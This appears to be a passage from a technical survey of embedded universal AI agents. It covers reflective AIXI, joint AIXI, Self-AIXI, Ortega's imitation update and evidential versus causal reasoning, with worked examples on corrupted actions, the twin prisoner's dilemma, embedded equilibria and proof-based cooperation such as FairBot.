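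Wyeth and colleagues themselves doubt another assumption, that all players use the same oracle. This matters most when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road without traffic rules, and each must choose left or right. Both choose left under one reflective oracle and right under another. If the drivers use different oracles, one may go left and the other right, and they collide even though each reasoned correctly from its own oracle's answers. Assuming a shared oracle therefore assumes some of the coordination that a theory of learning agents ought to explain.

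Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for players in general. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, and perhaps for members of a common culture. The environment need not contain an oracle, as long as it is among those the players consider.

### Limited computation and the agent as bits on a tape

In their talk on reflective AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect real systems to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. For example, a small program facing a powerful predictor may have the predictor's complete source code and still be unable to calculate the forecast before it has to choose. Limit computability doesn't help that program, because it doesn't guarantee a good approximation by any given time.

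Reflective AIXI has unlimited computation, so it never has to decide whether a calculation is worth the time, and faster hardware would not improve its choices. Wyeth and Hutter call the unlimited computation a serious limitation and say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring proposed a model that includes these limits. The environment computes the agent, so it determines how much time and memory the agent has, and it can rewrite or destroy the agent's code. They suggest imagining the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent and can be read and written like any other.

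Let πₜ be the agent's bits at time t, and let ρ be the designers' best model of the universe. An initial program π₁ has the value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here u is the utility of the sequence so far and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The formula contains no separate actions or percepts. The best agent is the program π₁ with the highest value among those no longer than a chosen limit, which represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write. In one example, the world is a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and utility is 1 as long as a pattern in the agent, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid them.

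The formula compares whole programs, so in Newcomb's problem, if ρ describes a predictor that reads π₁ and fills the opaque box only for programs that will take one box, one-boxing programs have the higher value. But an environment that can read an agent's code can also arbitrarily give it lower rewards than other agents. Orseau and Ring point out that, for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

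Orseau and Ring handle self-reference without an oracle by calculating the value of each possible program from the outside and selecting the best. That program may or may not reason about itself. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their objection is fair about learning. The definition identifies a best program without describing how that program forms beliefs or plans, and it has no theorem comparable to the convergence results for reflective agents. Which program is best also depends entirely on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into what ρ should be for our own universe.

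## What changes when an agent treats its own actions as evidence?

Reflective AIXI can model an exact copy of itself, but it still treats its own next action as an outside input and learns nothing from choosing it. Other agents use self-prediction, assigning probabilities to their own future actions as well as to percepts, so each action they take is data. The proposals differ in which beliefs the agent may update on that data.

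### Joint AIXI

The most direct approach is to apply the universal prior to the whole history. In joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in 2025, each hypothesis is a program that generates both the actions and the percepts. Let ν(a | h) be the probability that program ν gives to action a after history h, and let w(ν | h) be the program's weight at that point. When joint AIXI considers an action, it first updates the weights on that action:

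w(ν | h, a) = w(ν | h) · ν(a | h) / Σ w(ν′ | h) · ν′(a | h), summed over every program ν′

In AIXI, w(ν | h, a) equals w(ν | h). The extra factor ν(a | h) makes joint AIXI an evidential agent. Programs that gave the action a high probability gain weight, so their predictions of the next percept count for more. Joint AIXI plans many steps ahead, but it predicts each percept without conditioning on later actions. This is the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues.

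As an example, suppose an agent can pull a lever at a cost of 1, after which a machine pays out either 10 or nothing. Two programs have equal weight. In the first, the machine pays out and the agent pulls the lever with probability 0.8. In the second, the machine pays nothing and the agent pulls with probability 0.2. The lever does not affect the machine in either program. Conditioning on a pull raises the first program's weight to 0.8, and conditioning on waiting lowers it to 0.2:

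pull: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

wait: 0.2 × 10 = 2

Joint AIXI therefore pulls the lever. If the weights had stayed at one half, pulling would have been worth 4 and waiting 5.

### Can joint AIXI learn a simple environment?

Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything the programs in its prior can produce. The prior therefore lacks a grain of truth, and Joint AIXI isn't guaranteed to predict well. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter studied the worst case, in which the actions can form any sequence, as if an adversary had picked them.

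In Wyeth and Hutter's simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward equals its choice. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But they prove that joint AIXI fails to learn it on at least one infinite sequence of actions, where the probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed margin. This can happen because programs in a joint mixture also gain weight by predicting actions, so a program that has predicted the actions well can outweigh one that contains the right rule for rewards.

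A small change, normalisation, removes this failure. It rescales the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol so that they always add up to 1, even though some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The original version's mistake in the test environment is therefore to keep expecting no reward to arrive, rather than to expect the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

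The negative result is weaker than it looks, because the bad sequence of actions is incomputable and joint AIXI might never produce it. In the test environment, an agent that always chose 1 would get the highest possible reward, and its history would be so regular that joint AIXI would predict it correctly. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

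Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, cites the result as a caution about models trained on whole transcripts of actions and responses. Such a model may predict the transcripts well but not how the world will respond to actions that someone else selects. Suwandi's own analysis uses a mixture in which choosing an action does not change the weights.

### Self-AIXI

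*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed Self-AIXI, a self-predicting agent with one mixture over policies and another over environments. It updates the policy weights only on its actions and the environment weights only on its percepts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its mixture over policies predicts. AIXI instead assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

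Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace planning with learning. AIXI searches through all possible futures at every step and reuses none of that work at the next. Practical systems such as the game-playing program MuZero save effort by training a network to predict the moves that their search will select. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of this method. The team compared simple approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

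Self-AIXI waits in the lever example because its mixtures treat the agent and the machine as independent, but its actions are still evidence about its own future behaviour. For example, if it gives equal weight to a policy that works each day with probability 0.9 and one that works with probability 0.1, then working today raises its forecast of working tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.82. One formula in the original paper leaves out this update. Wyeth and colleagues consider the omission a slip, and point out that it would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

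Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's mixture of policies includes its own policy. They gave no interesting class of policies for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one using reflective oracles. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that no single departure from its usual behaviour would put it in a position where it expects to fall much further short of the best possible policy than it does now.

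### Corrupted actions

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines joint AIXI and Self-AIXI in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. It uses a joint mixture over actions and percepts, like joint AIXI, but maximises only over its next action, like Self-AIXI. The programs in its mixture can call a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses include its own policy and it learns to predict the history it produces.

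Wyeth also shows that, with the oracle, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. He concludes that the choice between them makes surprisingly little difference, which is fair for long-run prediction. But a constant factor can easily change a single decision, as in the lever example, where the joint mixture favours pulling and the separate mixtures favour waiting.

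An agent that maximises only over its next action does not assume that it will control the later ones. Wyeth illustrates the advantage with a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. Suppose that the robot earns 1 for cleaning a room and loses 10 for knocking over a container, and that in a radioactive room it knocks one over half the time, whatever it intends. AIXI values entering the room at 1, because it plans to make the right move there. After each accident it goes back with the same plan, because its model predicts percepts but not its own mistakes. Self-reflective AIXI learns that it behaves badly in such rooms, values entering at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, and stays out.

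Wyeth and Hutter had earlier devised a different remedy, now called hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates which actions it originally chose, so it can attribute to the environment any difference between those actions and the ones that occurred. This also works when a fault always swaps two actions, since the agent can learn to choose the one it doesn't want. Self-reflective AIXI does not compensate for the swap, so it chooses the action it wants and the other one happens. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants when it has control.

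Self-prediction also brings back the problem of very unlikely actions. If self-reflective AIXI read its own source code, it would presumably become almost certain of what it was about to do. Its prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so conditioning on another action would never require dividing by zero. But its conclusions might be as misleading as in Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example. Wyeth leaves this question open.

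### Sink or swim

An agent that doubts its future behaviour may reject a good plan. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but the agent may stay where it is because it is not sure that it would swim.

Suppose the home island gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the other island gives 1, while a drowned agent gets 0 forever. The jump takes one step and earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, and with value measured as a weighted average reward, staying is worth 0.5 and the plan to jump and swim is worth 0.9. If the agent assigns probability s to swimming once it is in the water, it values jumping at 0.9s. At s = 0.5 that is 0.45, so it stays. If it did jump, it would swim, because swimming would be worth 1 and sinking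 0. The agent is therefore wrong to doubt that it would swim, but it never discovers this because it never enters the water.

AIXI would jump because it assumes that it will choose well later. If a fault did make it sink, AIXI would drown, and the doubtful agent would have been right to stay. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, since an agent that always trusts its plans cannot allow for corrupted actions.

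The example also supports Wyeth's complaint that the "sensible off-policy" assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". Define the agent's shortfall as the value of the best policy minus the value the agent expects from its own predicted behaviour. The assumption requires the average shortfall after the worst possible next action to be less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the average shortfall after the action the agent takes. An agent that expects to stay has a shortfall of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island. In the water its shortfall would be 1 − s, which is 0.5 when s is 0.5. The ratio is then 1.25, so the assumption fails. It fails whenever s is below 5/9, which is exactly when the agent refuses to jump.

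Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and noted in 2025 that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The swimmer's trap resembles Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here the agent has an exaggerated fear of itself.

### The broken self-trust theorem

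Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a more transparent one about self-trust. The proposed theorem concerns an agent that acts in a deterministic environment and assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the combination of the true environment and its own actual policy. According to the theorem, for every margin ε there is a δ small enough that the agent's policy is within ε of the best one. In other words, an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing the best next action should do nearly as well as one that plans all the way ahead.

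In an added note, Wyeth describes the theorem as "currently broken". The proof assumes that the agent judges the value of every action correctly, but the agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes.

A small δ does not help the swimmer. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent certain that it will follow its actual policy, which is to stay on the island but to swim if it ever finds itself in the water. The other 0.1 per cent goes almost entirely to a hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. Its actual policy never jumps, so conditioning on a jump eliminates the 99.9 per cent and leaves almost only the hypothesis in which it sinks. The agent therefore expects to drown if it jumps, so it stays and gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. A smaller δ would not change this, because conditioning on a jump would still eliminate the trusted hypothesis.

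One repair is to require self-trust after every possible history, including those that the agent's policy never produces. An agent that predicted its own choices almost perfectly after every history would value each action almost correctly, so choosing the best next action each time would bring it close to the best policy. But the swimmer would have to know in advance that it would swim, and it had no way to learn this.

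Accidents could also provide the missing experience. Wyeth argues that if corruption gives every action some fixed minimum probability at every step, the agent's estimates converge to the true values and it eventually chooses nearly the best action. A swimmer that sometimes fell in by accident would discover that it swims, but the same faults would sometimes make it sink, with no chance to recover. Wyeth also suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair the proof, but does not work out how, and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

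### The case against learning from one's own actions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also starts from programs that generate both actions and observations, but argues that only the observations should count as evidence. After t steps, the weight of a program p is proportional to

w(p) · p(o₁ | a₁) · p(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … · p(oₜ | a₁o₁…aₜ)

There are no factors for the actions, so choosing an action doesn't change the weights. Any rewards are part of the observations.

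Ortega worries that an agent will interpret its own choices as it would interpret someone else's. For example, a doctor's decision to prescribe a strong drug is evidence that the patient is very ill, because the doctor has examined the patient. An agent that chooses the same drug without examining the patient has learned nothing about the patient. Ortega's rule therefore allows an agent to learn from other people's actions, which are among its observations, but not from its own.

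The danger is greatest for an agent like Ortega's, which draws a program at random according to the weights and takes the action that program generates, rather than maximising reward. Suppose it draws between the two working habits from the Self-AIXI example, and both programs make the same predictions about the world. If the agent updated on its own actions, one day of work would raise the chance of another to 0.82. After five such days, the odds in favour of the industrious program would be 59,049 to 1, although the agent had learned nothing about whether working brings more reward. An agent that maximises reward is less vulnerable, because such a shift affects its choices only if it also changes the rewards it expects.

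In return, Ortega obtains a guarantee about imitation. The agent receives a stream of questions, and a coin toss decides whether it sees the answer or must supply one. Suppose that each question has a single correct answer, that the coin is fair, and that a program of weight 2⁻²⁰ describes the world. The expected number of wrong answers over an infinite run is then at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14. If the agent must supply nine answers in ten, the bound is nine times as large. The guarantee requires that the coin toss be independent of the hidden answer, given what the agent has seen, and that the agent be unable to tell in advance whether it will have to answer.

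Ortega says that the results guarantee neither the highest reward nor safety. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that had learned in this way to copy one-boxers would take one box, but only because they did.

### When is the correlation real?

An agent that maximises reward can still use Ortega's update, and such an agent waits in the lever example. Whether waiting is right depends on why pulling and payment are correlated. In one version, a predictor reads the agent's code and makes the machine pay with probability 0.8 if the agent will pull and 0.2 if it will not. In another, a fair coin decides whether the machine pays, and the correlation exists only in the agent's prior.

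| Agent's own action | Value of pulling | Value of waiting | Choice | Average with the predictor | Average with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the machine | 7 | 2 | Pull | 7 | 4 |
| Not evidence about the machine | 4 | 5 | Wait | 2 | 5 |

The first row applies to joint AIXI and self-reflective AIXI, and the second to Self-AIXI and to Ortega's update with reward maximisation. Treating actions as evidence gains 5 per round when a predictor has responded to the agent, and loses 1 when the correlation exists only in the agent's prior. More rounds may not correct the mistake, because an agent that always makes the same choice gets no data about the other one.

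Ortega's rule also depends on how the programs divide up the possibilities. The two programs in the example could be merged into one, which first tosses a coin to decide whether the machine will pay and then generates the agent's action to match, with the same probabilities as before. In this merged program, the probability of payment given a pull is 0.8. Ortega's rule uses that figure, because it stops actions from changing the weights of programs but does not change the predictions within a program. Let c be the merged program's weight, with the rest divided equally between the original two. Pulling then beats waiting by

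5c − (1 − c) = 6c − 1

so a reward-maximising agent pulls whenever c is above 1/6. Joint AIXI pulls whatever c is, since its choice depends only on the total probability of each history. The causal rule of Everitt and colleagues had the same weakness as Ortega's, because its verdict changed when a modeller merged the hidden states.

Wyeth and Hutter briefly discuss a mixture with this same update. They prove that, whatever the actions, it gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives it. Joint AIXI's mixture lacks this property. They add that the mixture with this update seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, while judging both by causal standards. The merged program, for example, reasons evidentially inside but gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts.

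Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential update by arguing that the correlations in a universal prior are often not accidental. A program that describes a world with two similar agents is shorter if it uses the same code for both, so the prior gives more weight to worlds in which one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. This is a good reason to treat an action as evidence about a copy of the agent, or about a predictor that runs the agent's code, but not about a machine that has nothing in common with the agent, where a correlation in the prior may reflect only the choice of universal machine.

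## Do universal agents cooperate with copies of themselves?

AIXI cooperates with a copy of itself only if its prior gives enough weight to the false hypothesis that its own move causes the copy's move. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can cooperate for the better reason that both copies run the same code. But its cooperation also depends on its prior, and it may defect against its copy forever.

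### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Neither sees the other's move before choosing, and each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff in each column. But two identical deterministic programs with the same input make the same move, so the only possible payoffs are 3 and 1. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between such players is two Newcomb's problems side by side. The copy's move corresponds to the contents of the opaque box, and defecting adds 1 or 2 to the payoff whatever the copy does.

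### AIXI against a copy

No program in AIXI's prior computes AIXI, so AIXI cannot represent its copy exactly, but it can represent simple substitutes. Suppose it gives weight q to "the other mirrors my move" and the remaining weight to "the other always defects". AIXI's prior can include the mirror program because AIXI sees the other player's move only after making its own. The derivation that follows is this report's own. The expected payoffs are

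cooperate: 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1

so AIXI cooperates exactly when q is above 1/3. If the remaining weight is on "the other always cooperates" instead, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5 − 4q, which raises the threshold to 1/2.

In Newcomb's problem the corresponding threshold was about 0.001, because the prize was a thousand times the sure payment. Here the payoffs are closer together, and the threshold is 1/3. If the mirror program is one bit longer than "always defects", q is 1/3 and AIXI is indifferent. If it is two bits longer, AIXI defects. As in Newcomb's problem, a program that models ordinary physics would need a special clause to make a separate machine respond to AIXI's move, so an AIXI that has learned ordinary physics would almost certainly defect in a single round.

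More rounds may not change this. If both copies defect, each sees the other defect, which both hypotheses predicted with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of the mirror program is

q × 1 / (q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1) = q

Two copies that always defect therefore never see any evidence that separates the two hypotheses, even after a thousand rounds.

An AIXI that plans ahead may still choose to experiment. With n rounds left, cooperating once as a test is better than always defecting if q is above 1/(2n + 1), which is about 0.005 for 100 rounds. Its copy has the same history, so it runs the same test in the same round. Each then sees the other cooperate, which rules out "always defects", and both cooperate until the end. The mirror hypothesis predicts every move correctly, even though it is wrong about how the copy works.

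A fuller prior would also include programs in which the other player cooperates whatever AIXI does. These programs fit a run of mutual cooperation just as well and give AIXI a reason to defect. If AIXI defected, its copy would defect in the same round, which would rule these programs out.

### Why agents outside their own model reach Nash equilibria

Classical game theory excludes the mirror hypothesis. It assumes that players choose independently, so an agent predicts the other's move from the history alone. Meulemans and colleagues call an agent decoupled if it leaves itself out of its model in this way. Let y be the probability that the other player cooperates:

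cooperate: 3y

defect: 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y

Defecting is better by 1 + y, whatever y is. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which requires a grain of truth, shows how decoupled agents come to play such equilibria in repeated games. Each player chooses the best response to its forecasts, and learning makes its forecasts of actual play accurate, so each comes to respond to what the other really does, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The players may still have false beliefs about moves that nobody makes. But if they see every move and know their own payoffs, their play is close to that of some Nash equilibrium.

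Decoupled agents can cooperate in a long game if defecting brings retaliation. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. This relies on threats rather than similarity, so it works between strangers, but not in a single round.

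A better model of the copy does not help either if the agent treats its own action as an outside input. Reflective AIXI can know that its opponent is an exact copy, but it still defects for the same reason that a causal agent takes both boxes when the predictor runs its code. The copy also defects, so each gets a payoff of 1.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, gives the agent beliefs about whole universes. Each universe generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, as the programs in Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI do, and the agent updates on both. In a two-player game, each universe specifies a policy for both players. Within any one universe the players choose independently, given the history, so their moves are linked only by the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

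Suppose there are two universes with equal weight. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.18. The expected payoffs are

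cooperate: 3 × 0.82 = 2.46

defect: 5 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.72

The agent cooperates. A decoupled agent would keep the probability at one half, which makes cooperating worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

Meulemans and colleagues use the term functional similarity for the link between an agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes any other players. With w for the agent's prior, the degree of similarity in one universe is

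S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

S is positive if the agent thinks π and ν occur together more often than they would by chance. Its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much learning one tells the agent about the other. In the example, each universe, policy and environment has weight 1/2, so S is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. If S is zero in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

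Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures any coupling, including coupling between dissimilar agents. If the two players in each universe had opposite tendencies, the mutual information would still be 1 bit. But cooperating would then be evidence that the other player would defect, so the agent would defect.

### Does simplicity favour similar agents?

A program for a universe with two unrelated agents has to describe both, which takes 2k bits if each description takes k bits. A program for a universe with two copies of one agent needs only k bits plus a short instruction to run the same code twice. A simplicity prior therefore gives a particular universe with two copies about 2ᵏ times as much weight as a particular universe with two unrelated k-bit agents.

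Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior contains some coupling between policies and environments, whichever universal machine defines it. They also prove that there is no upper limit on how similar a policy and an environment can be, by building both around the same complicated subroutine. They do not prove that the coupling is strong enough to make an agent cooperate in a given game.

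The argument from code length may also fail to justify the high initial probability that Meulemans and colleagues give to another player being a copy. There may be as many as 2ᵏ different partners whose code is k bits long, so the universes with unrelated agents can have as much total weight as those with copies. The initial probability of facing a copy then depends mostly on how many bits it takes to encode the instruction "run the same code again", and hardly at all on how complex the agent is. Observation can raise this probability later, because each matching move rules out some unrelated partners but no copies.

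### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents, building on the "dependency equilibria" of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs when it counts each action as evidence. Those beliefs must also assign the correct probabilities to everything that actually happens.

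When both players cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, correct beliefs assign probability 1 to mutual cooperation, so they don't determine what the other player would do if the agent defected. The definition resolves this by taking a limit. Suppose the agent believes that both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Then if one defects, so does the other, and this remains true as ε goes to zero. Cooperating therefore yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

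If the agent instead assigns probability ε to the case where it defects and the other cooperates, defecting is worth 5 and the equilibrium disappears. In the limit, both sets of beliefs fit the actual play perfectly, so the agent cannot tell from observation which is right.

An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a shared probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows. The distribution might reflect genetic kinship, for example, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself. All the agents know one another's policies, and they use the distribution to work out what an action that nobody takes would imply. If the distribution implies that the other players would keep to their actual policies whatever the agent did, an embedded equilibrium in a one-shot game is also a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation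 is an embedded equilibrium as long as a defecting agent would expect the other to cooperate with probability at most one half. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the converse does not hold.

The main convergence theorem covers agents that play the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each agent must plan optimally given its beliefs and give every possible history positive probability. Its beliefs must also contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself. Then, for every ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' forecasts of all future play are within ε of the truth and their policies are optimal given those forecasts. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

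Universal agents with a reflective oracle can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best response, even with a grain of truth. Their counterexample uses a specially chosen universal machine and also applies to Self-AIXI. They say it disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the "sensible off-policy" assumption fails only in exotic cases.

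Convergence does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in environments with unknown rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. These beliefs can work like a dogmatic prior, under which the agent treats any departure from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

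### A repeated game between copies

In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two copies can discover that they are copies while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents care only about the current round, so threats have no effect. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from a prior over deterministic policies. The two agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they are copies, but they don't know this at the start.

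With these payoffs, an agent playing against a copy of itself gains 1 by cooperating, since both get 2 instead of 1. Against an unrelated player, it gains 1 by defecting, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is below one half, so both begin by defecting. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in each of the first k rounds. A copy always matches the agent's moves, while an unrelated player matches them with probability mₖ. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

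P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ)

This is above one half when α is greater than mₖ / (1 + mₖ), which is the condition that Meulemans and colleagues derive.

For example, let α be 0.1 and let 5 per cent of the prior be on policies that always defect. Suppose that in each round, half of the other policies that have defected so far switch to cooperation. Then mₖ is 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ.

| Rounds of mutual defection | mₖ | P(copy) | Next move |
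|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

Both cooperate in the fifth round, which raises P(copy) to 0.79, and they cooperate from then on. If α were 0.04, P(copy) would never rise above 0.45 and the copies would defect forever. As with AIXI, no number of rounds of mutual defection could distinguish a copy from the 5 per cent of policies that always defect, because both hypotheses predict mutual defection equally well.

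Meulemans and colleagues show that decoupled agents behave the same way, with the same threshold for α, if their prior includes AIXI's mirror program, an environment that copies their move. They argue that a high α is easier to justify for a universe with two copies than for the mirror, which they call ad hoc. Their argument is convincing when the agent knows that the other player is a separate machine. In an abstract game with no other history, though, a program that returns its input is also very short. The two hypotheses also make different predictions if the players see different things, because a model of the copy can compute what the agent's code would do with the other player's observations, while the mirror just repeats the agent's move.

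An embedded agent can also mistake a different program for a copy of itself. Suppose α is above one half and the other player is a simple program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates from the start, and every round makes it more confident that it is playing a copy. It gets 2 each round and never discovers that it could get 3 by defecting.

### Cooperation by reading source code

Programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round without any prior about similarity. In the simplest scheme, a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, but adding a single space to either copy would make both defect.

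*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof to avoid this fragility. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, in a fixed formal system, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on whether it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

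They do cooperate, because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and □P the statement that P is provable in the formal system.

1. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate. This follows from FairBot's definition, so the system proves □P → P.
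2. Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □A → A, for any statement A, then it also proves A.
3. The system therefore proves P. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent that defects therefore gets 1, and one that cooperates gets at most 3, so no program scores higher against FairBot than another FairBot does. FairBot does not always get the highest score available, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 3, when defecting would have given it 5.

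FairBot's search has no time limit, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the method to agents with limited resources. Another program uses no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating its opponent, and otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates. A program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε on average against this one, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other.

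This kind of cooperation does not require evidential reasoning. The opponent reads the submitted program, so choosing a program causes the opponent's move, and a causal decision theorist can submit FairBot. So could AIXI, if it had learned how its opponent responds to different programs. However, the players must be transparent to each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that real agents usually have some outside information about one another. This information rarely includes complete source code. Embedded agents can cooperate with less information, because they need only a good enough reason to think that the other player is similar.

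### Correlation and control

A causal decision theorist objects that cooperating is good news about the agent's copy but doesn't influence what the copy does. In the first universe of the two-universe example, where each player cooperates nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. In the second, cooperating is worth 0.3 and defecting 1.4. Defecting is better in both, and the agent's move doesn't change which universe it is in. The evidential calculation still favours cooperating, by 2.46 to 1.72, because it evaluates cooperating mostly in the first universe and defecting mostly in the second.

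Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning is correct only when the agent is separate from the system it models. An embedded agent's decision is part of the universe, and no outside force can change it while everything else stays the same. In their description, the agents act as if their choices determined which universe they live in. This reply is strong for exact deterministic copies with the same input, because there is no universe in which one cooperates and the other defects.

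The reply is weaker when the players' choices are partly random. In the first universe, an agent defects one time in ten and the other player still cooperates nine times in ten, so the causal theorist's comparison describes something that happens. Even for deterministic copies, a causal theorist can imagine a fault that changes one machine's move but not the other's, and hold that this is the right way to measure what the agent controls.

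An evidential agent may cooperate even if the other player is not an exact copy. If the other player matches the agent's move with probability r, whichever move the agent makes, the expected payoff is 3r for cooperating and 5 − 4r for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation between sufficiently similar players "superrationality", and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies the idea to distant civilisations.

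Two evidential copies get 3 each and two causal copies get 1 each, but causal theorists reply that each causal agent did the best it could against a defector. These theorists can still agree that a programmer should make the copies cooperate, because the programmer writes the code that both copies run and so causes both moves, while each copy causes only its own move.

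## What should an agent expect when it can be copied or deleted?

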